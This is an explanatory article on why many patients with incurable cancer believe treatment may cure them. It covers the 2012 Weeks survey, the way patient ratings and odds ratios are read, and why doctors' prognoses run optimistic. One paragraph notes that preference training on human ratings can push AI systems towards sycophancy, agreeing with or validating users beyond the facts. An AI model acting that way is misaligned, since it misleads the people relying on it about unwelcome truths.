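# Optimistic misunderstanding of prognosis and patients' ratings of candid doctors

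## Prognosis, incurable cancer and patient ratings

Incurable cancer is cancer that doctors do not expect any available treatment to eliminate, though treatment may prolong life or relieve symptoms. Research on how patients and doctors talk about it has led to the claim that many patients believe their treatment may cure them, that their doctors' forecasts also tend to be too hopeful, and that patients who understand that treatment will not cure them rate their doctors' communication lower. The finding about ratings comes from *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012), a US survey of 1,193 people with advanced lung or colorectal cancer. Readers often take this finding as proof that patients punish candid doctors.

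The survey supports a claim about patients who understood, and extending that claim to candid doctors is an inference. It covered what patients understood and how they rated their doctors, but nobody recorded what the doctors had said. Weeks and colleagues say they cannot comment on that, though they warn that honest oncologists (cancer specialists) may be at risk of lower ratings. Candor means that when a patient wants to know the likely outcome, the doctor says what he or she believes, without distorting it. A patient's understanding does not show whether the doctor was candid, because a patient can hear plain words and refuse to believe them, or hear vague ones and work out the truth from a scan report. *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* lists three possible sources of unrealistic hope: ineffective communication, a choice not to believe that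 the disease is incurable, and optimism as a way of coping. Of these, only ineffective communication is clearly the doctor's doing.

### Metastatic cancer and palliative chemotherapy

Metastatic cancer is cancer that has spread from where it started to a distant part of the body. For many types, doctors also call it stage 4. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Metastatic Cancer*, cells invade nearby tissue, enter the lymphatic system or bloodstream, lodge in small vessels elsewhere, and grow there into a tiny tumor that then acquires its own blood supply. Most of the spreading cells die on the way. Those that survive are still the original type of cancer, so doctors treat breast cancer that has spread to the lung as breast cancer. Colon cancer tends to spread to the liver, lungs and lining of the abdomen, and lung cancer often spreads to the bones, brain, liver or adrenal glands.

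An earlier edition of the institute's guide, also titled *Metastatic Cancer*, stated that current treatments can cure some types of metastatic cancer but not most. Chemotherapy, or treatment with drugs that kill cancer cells, has a good chance of permanently clearing certain lymphomas, leukemias and testicular cancers, according to Get Palliative Care's *What Is Palliative Chemotherapy?*. The patients in the 2012 survey had stage IV lung or colorectal cancer, which chemotherapy had essentially no chance of curing.

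Patients with incurable cancer can also live for years. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) reports that five-year relative survival (survival compared with that of people without cancer) for all metastatic disease was 35% for diagnoses made between 2015 and 2021, up from 17% in the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the figure rose from 2% to 10% for metastatic lung cancer and from 8% to 18% for metastatic rectal cancer. The surveyed patients learned of their disease between 2003 and 2005, partway through this improvement, so a patient who hopes for several more years today is less likely to be mistaken than one was then. But surviving five years is different from being cured, and many long-term survivors still have cancer that treatment is holding in check.

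Doctors give palliative chemotherapy to extend life or ease symptoms, without expecting it to cure the cancer. Marie Curie's *What is palliative chemotherapy?* (2026), a guide from a British end-of-life charity, gives the example of someone whose cancer of the esophagus has spread and who can no longer swallow easily. The drugs may shrink the tumor enough for the person to eat, but the cancer remains. Palliative chemotherapy sometimes lengthens life as well. For metastatic lung and colorectal cancer, Weeks and colleagues described the typical gain in clinical trials as weeks or months. The treatment also has side effects, which can be worse in someone who is already weak.

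Patients can easily misunderstand the purpose of palliative chemotherapy, because the drugs are the same ones doctors use when they hope to cure, and they usually come in the same repeated cycles. The charity Marie Curie warns that doctors may not use the word "palliative" and may instead talk of controlling the cancer. The word's meaning also varies. The National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms defines "palliative therapy" only as relief of symptoms and suffering, but "palliative chemotherapy" usually also includes trying to prolong life. When a doctor truthfully reports that the tumor has shrunk, a patient may naturally but wrongly conclude that a cure has begun.

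The National Cancer Institute's *Understanding Cancer Prognosis* distinguishes cure from remission, which patients may confuse. Cure means that no trace of the cancer remains and that it will never come back. Remission means only that the signs and symptoms have lessened or, in a complete remission, disappeared. Cancer cells can stay in the body for years after a complete remission, so doctors hesitate to promise a cure even to patients who are doing very well.

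### What a prognosis is

A prognosis is an estimate of how a disease will go. It can cover whether treatment can cure the patient, how long the patient is likely to live, and what the illness will probably be like. Doctors consider the type of cancer, how far it has spread, how abnormal its cells look, and the patient's age, general health and response to treatment. They compare these with records of earlier patients. The National Cancer Institute calls the result an educated guess because doctors cannot use figures for a large group to predict exactly what will happen to one patient, and because survival takes years to observe, so the figures may come from patients who had older treatments.

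Weeks and colleagues point out that life expectancy is uncertain, whereas whether chemotherapy can cure metastatic lung or colorectal cancer is not. A doctor may honestly say "I don't know" when a patient asks how long they will live, but the same answer to "will this cure me?" would be evasive. Prognostic disclosure can mean telling a patient that the disease is incurable or telling them how long they may live. A doctor can do one without the other, and studies differ in which they count.

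Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, distinguished the formulated prognosis, the survival estimate the doctor privately thinks most likely, from the communicated prognosis, the estimate the doctor tells the patient or says they would tell. A candid doctor's two estimates match, but both may be wrong. If a doctor sincerely expects a patient to live a year and says so, but the patient dies in three months, the doctor was still candid and the patient was far too hopeful through no fault of their own. This is another reason not to infer a doctor's honesty from a patient's beliefs.

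### From concealment to consent

Telling patients about incurable disease is a fairly recent custom among doctors. Sisk, Frankel and colleagues (2016) recount in *The Truth about Truth-Telling in American Medicine* that for most of American history doctors deliberately withheld information, and their profession accepted it. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* collects some of the mid-century surveys. In 1953, 31% of 442 doctors in Philadelphia said they always told patients the details of a cancer diagnosis. In a 1960 survey of 5,000 doctors, 16% said they always told patients. In 1961, 90% of 219 doctors in Chicago said they generally did not. The questions differed, so these figures can't show a trend, but in each survey most doctors did not always tell patients.

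Interviewers for the American Cancer Society asked adults whether doctors who find cancer should tell the patient. A clear yes came from 63% in 1948, 64% in 1955 and 60% in 1962. Most people therefore favored telling patients when most doctors did not, though a large minority did not give a clear yes.

Doctors later changed their minds about telling patients they had cancer. Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, sent the 1961 questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients. The response rate of 38% is poor, and academic doctors may have changed their views sooner than others. But even if every non-responder had opposed telling, more than a third of the whole group would have favored it, compared with about one in ten in 1961. Curiously, doctors in both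 surveys cited clinical experience as the main basis for their policy, though they had reached opposite conclusions. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still relying on emotional conviction rather than properly designed studies.

The practice of telling patients their diagnosis changed first. In 2001, Lamont and Christakis wrote that almost all US patients with cancer learned their diagnosis, but it remained unclear how many understood what it meant for their survival. *Disclosing the Truth*, however, describes non-disclosure as still dominant in everyday practice in various countries.

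Patients' understanding of their prognosis matters partly because it bears on their consent to treatment. Law and professional ethics both require informed consent, which is a patient's agreement to a specific treatment after the doctor has explained it. Under *2.1.1 Informed Consent* (2024), part of the American Medical Association's ethics code, a doctor should check that the patient can understand the information and decide freely. The doctor should then explain the diagnosis, the nature and purpose of the proposed treatment, and the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment.

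That list does not mention prognosis separately. But it is hard to see how a doctor could explain the purpose and expected benefits of palliative chemotherapy without making clear that it will not cure the cancer. It is less clear whether the explanation must include life expectancy, since a doctor might describe what the drugs usually achieve without giving a number of months. Weeks and colleagues raise the more demanding possibility that consent to a long course of treatment is truly informed only if the patient's understanding lasts, which a single conversation at the start may not ensure.

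Patients may also decline to hear their prognosis. Under the AMA's *2.1.3 Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), withholding information without a patient's knowledge or consent is unethical except in emergencies, but doctors should honor a genuine request not to hear certain things, and they may convey bad news over several conversations. A doctor who stays silent at the patient's request has not failed to be candid, but a survey of beliefs might not distinguish that doctor's patient from the patient of a doctor who dodged the question.

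### How to read patient ratings

Hospitals and researchers commonly measure a doctor's communication by asking patients about it. The 2012 survey used five questions from a standard American set. They asked how often the patient's doctors listened carefully, explained things understandably, gave as much information about the treatments as the patient wanted, encouraged questions, and showed courtesy and respect. The researchers added up the answers and rescaled the total to give a communication score from 0 to 100. For example, if each question had four possible answers, from "never" (0 points) to "always" (3 points), a patient who answered "always" four times and "usually" once would have 14 points out of 15, or a score of 93.

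None of the five questions covers whether the doctor told the truth about the outcome. The closest one is about whether patients got as much information as they *wanted*, so someone who wanted to hear nothing about dying, and heard nothing, can honestly give full marks. The score is a useful measure of the patient's experience of the doctor, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the patient came away well informed.

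Studies in this field usually report the connection between scores and beliefs as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. Suppose that of 100 patients who give their doctors top scores, 80 think chemotherapy might cure them and 20 do not, so the odds are 80/20, or 4. Of 100 patients who give low scores, 60 think so and 40 do not, so the odds are 1.5. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds are the same in both groups.

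Eighty is only a third more than sixty, so the odds ratio of 2.7 does not mean that the mistaken belief is 2.7 times as common among the patients who give top marks. Lamont and Christakis caution that odds ratios can seem to overstate a difference when the outcome is common, so they converted some of their own into ratios of probabilities; one odds ratio of 0.66 became 0.74. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities. If 8 patients in 100 held the belief in one group and 6 in 100 in the other, the first figure would again be a third larger, but the odds ratio would be 1.36. Mistaken belief in a cure is common, so the odds ratios in this literature make differences look larger than the percentages do.

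Published odds ratios generally come with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is. If the range includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. Many odds ratios are also adjusted, meaning that researchers used a statistical model to try to account for other differences between the groups, such as age or education.

Statistical adjustment can account only for what the researchers measured, which limits a survey more than an experiment. An association between expecting a cure and rating one's doctor higher could arise in several ways. Doctors may have given an optimistic picture, and patients may have liked them for it. Hopeful people might answer both sets of questions cheerfully, whatever the doctor said. Patients who like their doctor might have more confidence in the drugs the doctor prescribes. Patients who know they are dying might also think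 less of everyone involved in their treatment.

If researchers randomly assigned patients to hear either a frank or a vague account of their prognosis, hopeful and gloomy people would each be split roughly evenly between the two groups, given enough patients. If the groups' ratings then differed by more than chance would produce, researchers could attribute the difference to the account itself. But they cannot ethically assign dying patients to be misled, so they have to randomize something close to candor, such as whether a doctor receives training in how to discuss a prognosis.

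Ratings like these now also shape AI systems. In preference training, developers adjust an AI model towards answers that people rate higher, or that another model predicts they would. If people give unwelcome truths lower ratings, this training could encourage sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts warrant.

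## What patients with incurable cancer believe about cure

Researchers who study whether patients with incurable cancer expect a cure have asked about several different beliefs, but readers often treat the answers as one finding. A patient may have a view on whether the cancer is curable at all, whether the current treatment might cure it, whether the doctors are trying to cure it, and how long he or she will live. Patients can easily be realistic about one of these and too optimistic about another. For example, a woman might know that her doctors are only trying to hold the cancer back and still think the drugs could get rid of it, or a man might accept that nothing will cure him but expect to live for ten years when his doctor expects one.

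*Assessment Tools to Examine Illness Understanding in Patients with Advanced Cancer* (Tu, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 articles from 16 randomized trials and found that patients' accuracy varied widely depending on what they were asked about. Between 35% and 84% of patients were right about whether their cancer was curable, and 26% to 88% were right about what their treatment was for or could do. Only 6% to 33% gave a realistic estimate of how long they would live. These ranges are a rough guide because the trials had different patients, questions and rules for what counted as right. One Saudi trial was well outside the ranges, with only 5% to 8% of its patients rejecting, at the start, the idea that chemotherapy helps bring about a full recovery.

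Two of the trials asked the same patients more than one question. In the first, 151 patients received either usual care or early palliative care, which adds specialist help with symptoms and coping to cancer treatment. Researchers asked them whether their cancer was curable and whether a goal of their treatment was to "get rid of all my cancer". Over six months, 83% of the early palliative care group stayed or became accurate about curability, but 44% did so about the goal. In the usual care group, the figures were 60% and 32%. Many patients apparently said both that their cancer was incurable and that their treatment aimed to remove all of it.

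In the other trial, which had 186 patients, nearly nine in ten said two weeks after deciding on treatment that their doctor's goal was to control the cancer, ease symptoms or prolong life. Only about half said that chemotherapy was not at all likely to cure them. A large minority had therefore understood what their doctor was trying to do but still thought, or hoped, that the result might be better. A survey that asked only about their own expectations would have made these patients look uninformed.

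Beliefs about length of life are harder to judge as right or wrong. D'Mello, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Beliefs in Patients with Advanced Cancer Receiving Outpatient Palliative Care*, object to the usual term "prognostic awareness" because it implies that the truth about survival can be known. Researchers have also used very different standards for accuracy. In the trials that Tu and colleagues reviewed, one team accepted any estimate under five years, while another required patients to expect a year or less. Patients often overestimate their survival, but that is a separate mistake from expecting a cure.

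### The 2012 survey

Weeks and colleagues studied whether patients believed treatment might cure them. They selected 710 people with lung cancer and 483 with colorectal cancer from a national study of about 10,000 people newly diagnosed with either disease. The national study recruited in five US regions, five large health maintenance organizations and 15 Veterans Affairs facilities. All the selected patients had cancer that had already spread at diagnosis, had chosen chemotherapy, and were still alive when interviewers telephoned four to seven months later. If a patient was too ill to talk, the interviewer spoke to someone who could answer for them.

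The interviewers began with "After talking with your doctors about chemotherapy" and then asked "how likely did you think it was" that the drugs would cure the cancer. They asked the same question about living longer and about relief from problems the cancer was causing. Patients could answer "very likely", "somewhat likely", "a little likely", "not at all likely" or "don't know". Because the questions were in the past tense, a patient might have reported what she thought after seeing her doctor months before, rather than what she thought on the day of the call.

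The researchers counted only "not at all likely" as an accurate answer about cure. They classed every other response as inaccurate, including "a little likely", "don't know" and refusals to answer. By this measure, 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients were inaccurate, or about 74% of the whole sample. Both the lung and colorectal cancer patients thought the drugs were more likely to extend their lives than to cure them.

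These percentages count all patients who did not rule out a cure, a broader group than those who expected one. Weeks and colleagues worded their summary carefully, writing that the patients "did not report understanding" that a cure was not at all likely. News coverage was less precise. WMOT's headline, *Many terminal cancer patients mistakenly believe a cure is possible* (2012), fits patients who answered "a little likely" but not those who answered "don't know".

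There is a good case for the strict rule that only one answer was correct, because chemotherapy had essentially no chance of curing these patients. But the rule groups a patient who is confident of a cure with one who answers "a little likely" and means only that a cure isn't impossible. A prognostic misunderstanding is a stated belief about cure or survival that is far more hopeful than the medical evidence allows. "Very likely" clearly fits that definition, "a little likely" is arguable, and "don't know" hardly fits.

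Weeks and colleagues also classified the answers in two other ways, first counting "don't know" and refusals as accurate, and then counting only "very likely" as inaccurate. With a couple of exceptions, the same kinds of patients were more prone to error. This supports the findings about which groups were more often mistaken, but it does not show that 69% and 81% of patients expected a cure. Both figures would be lower under a more lenient rule if any patients gave the answers that rule reclassifies.

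*A study of motivations and expectations of patients seen in phase 1 oncology clinics* reports on 300 patients who had a consultation about joining a phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing a new treatment in people. Asked afterwards whether it would cure their cancer, 14% said yes, 49% said no and 37% did not know. The share who misunderstood is 51% under the rule that Weeks and colleagues used, which counts "did not know" as a mistake, but 14% if only a "yes" counts.

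### Which patients were more often mistaken

The largest differences in the 2012 survey were between racial and ethnic groups. Among patients with lung cancer, 63% of white patients gave an inaccurate answer, compared with 79% of Hispanic patients, 82% of Black patients and 88% of Asian or Pacific Islander patients. Among those with colorectal cancer, 74% of white patients and around 90% of each of the other three groups did so. The gap remained after adjusting for education, income and other factors, with odds ratios relative to white patients of 2.82 for Hispanic patients, 2.93 for Black patients and 4.32 for Asian or Pacific Islander patients, though the last estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.19 to 8.49).

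Weeks and colleagues concluded that cultural factors probably influence what patients believe, how doctors talk to them, or both. The survey can't separate these explanations. Doctors would be at fault if they spoke less plainly to Black or Hispanic patients, but not if those patients heard the same words and gave them less weight, or were less willing to tell a stranger on the telephone that they would not recover.

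Under the main rule, education made no significant difference once the researchers had adjusted for other factors. But when they counted only "very likely" as inaccurate, patients with a college degree had about half the odds of error of those who had not finished high school (odds ratio 0.49). Education apparently moved patients away from the most hopeful answer, but not all the way to "not at all likely".

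Patients in integrated health networks, where one organization coordinates a person's care, were somewhat more accurate (odds ratio for inaccurate beliefs 0.70). Weeks and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors can improve patients' understanding if they see it as part of their job. The difference is weak evidence for that conclusion because it appeared almost entirely among colorectal cancer patients, of whom 72% held inaccurate beliefs inside the networks and 85% outside. For lung cancer the figures were 69% and 70%. The overall difference was also not statistically significant when "don't know" answers and refusals were counted as accurate.

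Patients who had finished their first course of chemotherapy were only slightly less likely to answer inaccurately, and after adjustment the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Patients who rated their doctors' communication highly were more often mistaken, and this finding made the survey famous.

### Other questions, other rates

In earlier studies, a smaller share of patients were mistaken. Mackillop, Stewart and colleagues (1988), in *Cancer patients' perceptions of their disease and its treatment*, interviewed 100 patients at a cancer center in Kingston, Ontario, and sent matching questions to their doctors. Of 48 patients receiving palliative treatment, 16 (33%) believed the doctor was trying to cure them. Lamont and Christakis cite another study in which about a third of 190 patients with incurable metastatic cancer expected their treatment to cure them.

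Mackillop and colleagues also asked patients to estimate their chance of a cure. The doctors considered 41 patients completely incurable. Twenty of these patients agreed, 20 thought they had some chance, and one was unsure. Thirteen of the hopeful patients put their chance at 50% or better. By the standard of the 2012 survey, 21 of the 41 (51%) would count as inaccurate, including the one who was unsure. In the same clinic, the share of mistaken patients was lower, at a third, when the question was what the doctor intended.

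In 15 of the 16 cases where a patient wrongly thought the treatment was meant to cure, the doctor had not noticed the misunderstanding. Nearly all the doctors said they had described the treatment's purpose accurately. Mackillop and colleagues had not observed the consultations, so they could not tell whether the explanations had been too optimistic or the patients had resisted them.

In an Australian study, *Beliefs and practices of patients with advanced cancer*, Beadle, Yates and colleagues (2004) gave a written questionnaire with an "uncertain" option to people whose doctors expected them to live between three months and two years. Of the 145 who gave usable answers about curability, 31% believed their cancer was incurable, 42% were uncertain and 27% believed it was curable. A fair summary is that about a quarter of patients were mistaken, but if uncertainty counts as a failure to understand,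 as it did in the 2012 survey, the figure is 69%, the same as for the American lung cancer patients. The two studies' results appear to differ widely mainly because the researchers classified uncertain patients differently.

Weeks and colleagues offered two explanations for their higher figures: most earlier researchers had recruited at specialist centers, and most had asked whether the goal was cure or palliation instead of how likely a cure was. *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* helps to separate the two, because it used almost the same question as the 2012 national survey at a leading specialist hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Only 25 of 72 patients with stage IV disease (35%) answered accurately. This is roughly the same result as in the national survey, which suggests that the wording matters more than the type of hospital.

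In the New York study, about two-thirds of stage IV patients were inaccurate about their chance of a cure, even though the researchers judged answers more leniently. Three doctors reviewed each patient's records and judged whether that person's treatment could cure. A patient with colorectal cancer and a single tumor in the liver, for example, has some prospect of a cure and could accurately answer "somewhat likely." The hospital's nurses were also regularly asking patients about their values and their understanding of the illness, which should have helped.

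The lowest and most recent figure comes from *Feasibility of Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Outcome Measures in Incurable Cancer* (Seow, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 patients in Ontario who had all already heard their prognosis from a doctor. Twelve of them (17%) said the most likely outcome of their treatment was to cure the cancer completely. Nine of the 72 thought their doctors believed this too.

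The difference between 74% and 17% doesn't show that misunderstanding has fallen since the early 2000s, because the surveys asked different questions and the Ontario sample was unusual. Patients in Ontario had to choose whether complete cure, slowing the cancer, or comfort was the most likely outcome. A patient who thought she had a one-in-four chance of a cure would sensibly have chosen "slowing the cancer" and counted as accurate. In the 2012 survey, she would probably have said a cure was "a little likely" and counted as inaccurate. The Ontario patients came from only four oncologists, who identified eligible patients themselves and may have been better communicators than most, and 75% of the patients had been living with cancer for at least a year. With this question and sample, it is perhaps surprising that 17% still expected a complete cure.

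Studies that word a question differently also sample different patients, but an experiment can isolate the effect of wording. In *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*, Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 171 patients who had joined early-phase cancer trials to different forms of a question about benefit. One form was a belief question, which according to Duke Health asks how confident patients are that the treatment will work for them. Another was a frequency question, which asks how many patients in a trial might benefit. The average answer was 64 out of 100 for the belief question and 43 for the frequency question.

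Wording alone produced a large gap of 21 points. The two answers need not contradict each other, since a patient can think that fewer than half of patients will benefit and still expect to be one of them. The experiment concerned benefit in general, not cure, so its results can't be used to correct the 2012 figures. But the 2012 interviewers asked about "your cancer", and personal questions like that tend to draw more hopeful answers.

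### Hopeful answers and forgotten warnings

A patient who knows that chemotherapy will not cure her may still tell a telephone interviewer that a cure is "very likely" because she thinks it is important to stay positive. Her answer is inaccurate, but she does not hold a false belief. Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol (2013) raised this problem in *Talking with Patients about Dying*, a letter about the 2012 survey. In their own research, the most optimistic patients in early-phase trials commonly said their answers reflected the importance of expressing a positive attitude rather than an assessment of their prognosis.

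Meropol, in *Expert Point of View*, distinguishes between what patients "know" and what they "mean". Weinfurt, in a separate *Expert Point of View*, suggests that instead of discouraging expressions of hope, professionals might make sure patients are planning for every possible outcome. Planning is also a better clue to what someone believes than a single answer. A woman who tells an interviewer she'll be cured, but has just rewritten her will and chosen a guardian for her children, probably understands her prognosis.

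Weeks and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. Their interviewers had followed a script and promised patients that their doctors would not see the answers, but the researchers conceded that a skilled and sympathetic interviewer who probed further might have found more awareness. They also pointed out that 20% to 30% of patients did say a cure was not at all likely, so at least some patients could admit this to an interviewer.

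One experiment tested whether patients' private expectations are more accurate than the ones they report. Finkelstein, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy incentives and framing effects to minimize the influence of cognitive bias*, surveyed 200 patients with advanced cancer in Singapore. According to Duke-NUS's *SHAPE*, a description of the study's design, all of them had an expected survival of less than a year, and a random half could earn a reward for answers that matched their own doctor's prediction. If patients had been hiding accurate forecasts, the reward should have led some to report them, but it did not. Tu and colleagues report that 6% of patients in the reward group expected to live a year or less, against 11% of the others. About three in ten patients in each group said that their treatment would not cure them.

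This counts against the idea that most hopeful answers are only for show, but it isn't decisive. Someone who believes that saying "I am dying" will hasten death, or who cannot bear to say it, may not change the answer for a reward. The patients also had to match their doctor's forecast, which they may never have heard. Some patients probably do give hopeful answers they don't believe, but nobody has shown that most do.

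In another *Expert Point of View*, the palliative care specialist Bruera proposes three reasons for the inaccurate answers in the 2012 survey. Doctors may fail to explain the prognosis adequately. Patients may misunderstand what they hear, such as a report that the tumor has shrunk. Or they may understand the facts but deny them because they can't cope with them. Bruera thinks all three are probably at work, sometimes in the same person. Better explanations could help with the first two, while denial calls for compassion and respect for the patient's way of coping. None of the three reasons applies to a patient who knows the truth but speaks hopefully, because she has no false belief to correct.

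A patient can also hear the truth and still end up with false hope. Deborah Schrag, one of the researchers behind the 2012 survey, told WMOT that doctors do disclose that chemotherapy won't cure the cancer, but "we disclose quickly and then move on". Weeks and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers observed doctors and patients moving rapidly from the prognosis to treatment options and schedules, and patients came away falsely optimistic. A treatment schedule is easier to think about than death, and it gives an impression of progress.

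In the Australian study, the clinics' standard practice was to tell every patient that the cancer was incurable. Yet only 76 of the 145 patients recalled hearing this from their oncologist, and 28 recalled hearing that their cancer was curable. Nobody recorded the consultations, so some doctors may not have followed the standard practice. Of the 76 who remembered being told their cancer was incurable, 37 believed it, and the other 39 were unsure or thought they could be cured. Beadle and colleagues judged that communication with these 39 had been adequate, and that the patients had reinterpreted the bad news to make it easier to live with.

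Patients' understanding can also improve or worsen over time. In the New York study, 73 patients with cancer at various stages answered the question about cure more than once. Of the 38 whose first answer was inaccurate, 15 (39%) answered accurately on their last questionnaire. Of the 35 whose first answer was accurate, 7 (20%) answered inaccurately on their last. A doctor who finds that a patient has a good understanding at the start of treatment therefore can't assume that it will still be good six months later.

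### When "a cure is possible" is still a mistake

These studies all compare patients' beliefs with a correct answer, which is becoming less clear for some cancers. In *Curability of metastatic cancer*, Subramaniam, Bui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 126 cancer doctors, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, in September and October 2024. About 82% thought that patients with metastatic cancer can be cured. Their median estimates of the percentage of such patients who could be cured were 81% for testicular cancer, 32% for melanoma (a skin cancer), 16% for colorectal cancer, 13% for lung cancer, 3% for stomach cancer and 2% for esophageal cancer.

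The figures for lung and colorectal cancer mostly don't mean that the patients in the 2012 survey were right. Those patients were diagnosed between 2003 and 2005, before the newer treatments that have changed doctors' minds, and the interviewers asked them specifically about chemotherapy. Even in 2024, only 40% of the doctors thought a cure was a realistic possibility with chemotherapy, compared with 83% for immunotherapy. The exception is patients with only a few metastases, such as a single tumor in the liver. Surgeons can sometimes cure them by removing all the visible cancer, so any such patients in the 2012 survey who answered "somewhat likely" may have been right, though they were counted as wrong. This probably inflated the 81% for colorectal cancer a little.

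The doctors' percentages are opinions and rest on weak evidence. The respondents had chosen to take part, their median age was 39, and there is no agreed definition of a cure for metastatic cancer. Of the respondents, 95% would call a patient cured if the cancer had not progressed five years after treatment stopped, but only 17% would if the patient had gone five years without progression while still on treatment. Part of the optimism about immunotherapy comes from trials in which the survival curve (the share of patients still alive over time) falls at first and then levels off, suggesting that the remaining patients are safe. Subramaniam and colleagues warn that the leveling may only mean that researchers have not followed the patients for long enough, and that it also appears with treatments that nobody considers curative.

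Immunotherapy helps a patient's immune system attack the cancer, but doctors find it hard to predict whom it will help or for how long. For *Shifting Expectations of Novel Immunotherapy Treatments in Oncology*, Swallow (2025) interviewed 16 patients and 14 professionals in Scotland's health service about checkpoint inhibitors, a group of immunotherapy drugs. Some doctors complained that press reports of miracle cures had raised patients' hopes too high, but several patients had modest expectations. One man with kidney cancer did not think the treatment would eradicate it and would have counted it a major win if the cancer stopped progressing. A man with lung cancer, whose doctors had given him three weeks to live, asked again after treatment how long he had. His doctor said he didn't know, because he hadn't expected the man to still be alive.

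That man is hard to classify. If he now says that he may live for years, nobody can tell him he is wrong. If he says the drugs were meant to cure him, he is probably mistaken, since his doctors gave them to him when other treatments had stopped working. Many of the doctors in the Australian survey would agree with him that a cure is possible, but most wouldn't say he *has been* cured until he had gone at least several years without treatment.

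Whether a patient is wrong to think that a cure is possible therefore depends on the type of cancer, the treatment, and how great a chance the patient has in mind. The doctors estimated that someone with metastatic cancer of the esophagus has almost no chance of a cure. For someone with metastatic melanoma who is starting immunotherapy, "a little likely" is a fair answer, and "not at all likely", the only answer that Weeks and colleagues accepted, would be too pessimistic. "Very likely" would still be far too optimistic, because even for melanoma the typical doctor thought that about two patients in three could not be cured.

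Patients can now also be more pessimistic than their doctors. In The ASCO Post's *Understanding the link between prognostic perception and patient oncologist prognostic discordance*, the researcher Kah Poh Loh describes 19 patients who put their chance of a cure at zero while their oncologists put it higher. For 17 of them, the oncologist's estimate was still below 50%. Loh thinks such disagreements arise because better treatment has made it less clear whether a cure is possible, even in stage IV disease.

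In the survey by Subramaniam and colleagues, 83% of doctors thought a cure was a realistic possibility with immunotherapy, but only 44% said they tell patients so. Many avoided the word "cure" and preferred "remission" or "no evidence of disease", because cancer can return late. A patient on immunotherapy who believes a cure is possible may therefore share their doctor's private view, even if the doctor has never expressed it.

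## Why doctors' prognoses run optimistic

A patient who overestimates how long he will live may have got the idea from his doctor, who may have believed it too. In *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* (1999), Lamont and Christakis call the doctor's silent estimate (the formulated prognosis) "foreseeing" and telling it to the patient (the communicated prognosis) "foretelling". Doctors can be too optimistic at both steps, usually without realizing it when they foresee and sometimes on purpose when they foretell, which may leave the patient "twice removed from the truth".

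Candor concerns only how doctors communicate a prognosis, so a candid doctor can still be wrong. To judge how much of patients' false hope comes from a lack of candor, researchers have to measure doctors' predictions separately from what they tell patients, as Christakis and Lamont did in Chicago in 1996.

### Forecasts for hospice patients

For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000), Christakis and Lamont telephoned doctors who had just referred a patient to one of five hospice programs. They asked each doctor for a best estimate of how long the patient had to live, and later compared it with how long the patient lived. They analyzed estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients, most of whom had cancer.

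Half the patients died within 24 days. The researchers called a forecast accurate if the patient lived between about two-thirds and one and a third times as long as predicted, so a 90-day forecast was accurate if the patient died between day 60 and day 120. Only 20% of forecasts met this standard, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. Under a looser standard, which accepted forecasts from half to double the actual survival, 34% were accurate and 55% too optimistic.

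Christakis and Lamont also report that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. This is an average of ratios, so a few extreme cases can raise it a lot. A patient who dies two days after a forecast of 60 days contributes a ratio of 30. The median forecast was 77 days, about three times the median survival, and that ratio gives a better idea of the typical error. The proportional errors were largest for patients who died soonest, partly because a forecast for someone with ten days left can be at most ten days too short but months too long.

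In Christakis and Lamont's study, doctors' prognoses were less accurate the longer they had known the patient. One possible explanation is that doctors grow fond of patients and can't face losing them. In a commentary printed with the study, the doctor Julia Smith describes one of her own patients, a woman with metastatic breast cancer who came into the hospital with bleeding that Smith thought was reversible. Smith did not discuss resuscitation because she didn't want to frighten the woman. That night the woman went into shock and was put on a breathing tube in intensive care, which devastated and angered her husband.

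The Chicago figures give little support to this explanation. In the only estimate the paper reports for the length of the relationship, each extra year raised the odds of an overly pessimistic forecast by 12%, whereas affection should make forecasts more optimistic. Doctors who rated themselves as optimists, about three-quarters of the group, were about as accurate as the rest. Experience did seem to help, since the quarter of doctors who had practiced longest were less likely to err in either direction.

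Lamont and Christakis had suggested other causes in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, borrowing from research on how people judge their own risks. Smokers tend to rate their own chance of illness below that of the average smoker. A doctor might likewise think his patients do better than the survival curve because he looks after them well. He might be protecting himself from a painful fact, or he might wrongly assume that someone who is still up and about can't die within three months. These are plausible guesses, but the Chicago study did not test them.

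### What the doctors would have told their patients

Lamont and Christakis studied the second step, what doctors tell patients, in their 2001 paper. It focused on the patients with cancer and used the same telephone calls as the other Chicago paper, so the two should not count as independent evidence that doctors are optimistic. About two minutes and 20 questions after giving their own forecast, the doctors said what they would tell the patient if the patient or family insisted on a specific estimate. Nobody reminded them of their earlier answer, but they could ask to hear it. For 300 patients, the researchers could compare the doctor's own forecast with the one he or she would give the patient.

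| What the doctor would tell an insistent patient | Patients | Share | Doctor's average private forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same estimate | 111 | 37% | 117 days |
| A longer estimate | 85 | 28% | 81 days |
| No estimate | 68 | 23% | 92 days |
| A shorter estimate | 36 | 12% | 128 days |

Doctors were most inclined to lengthen survival estimates for the patients they expected to die soonest. When they changed an estimate, they added time more than twice as often as they subtracted it.

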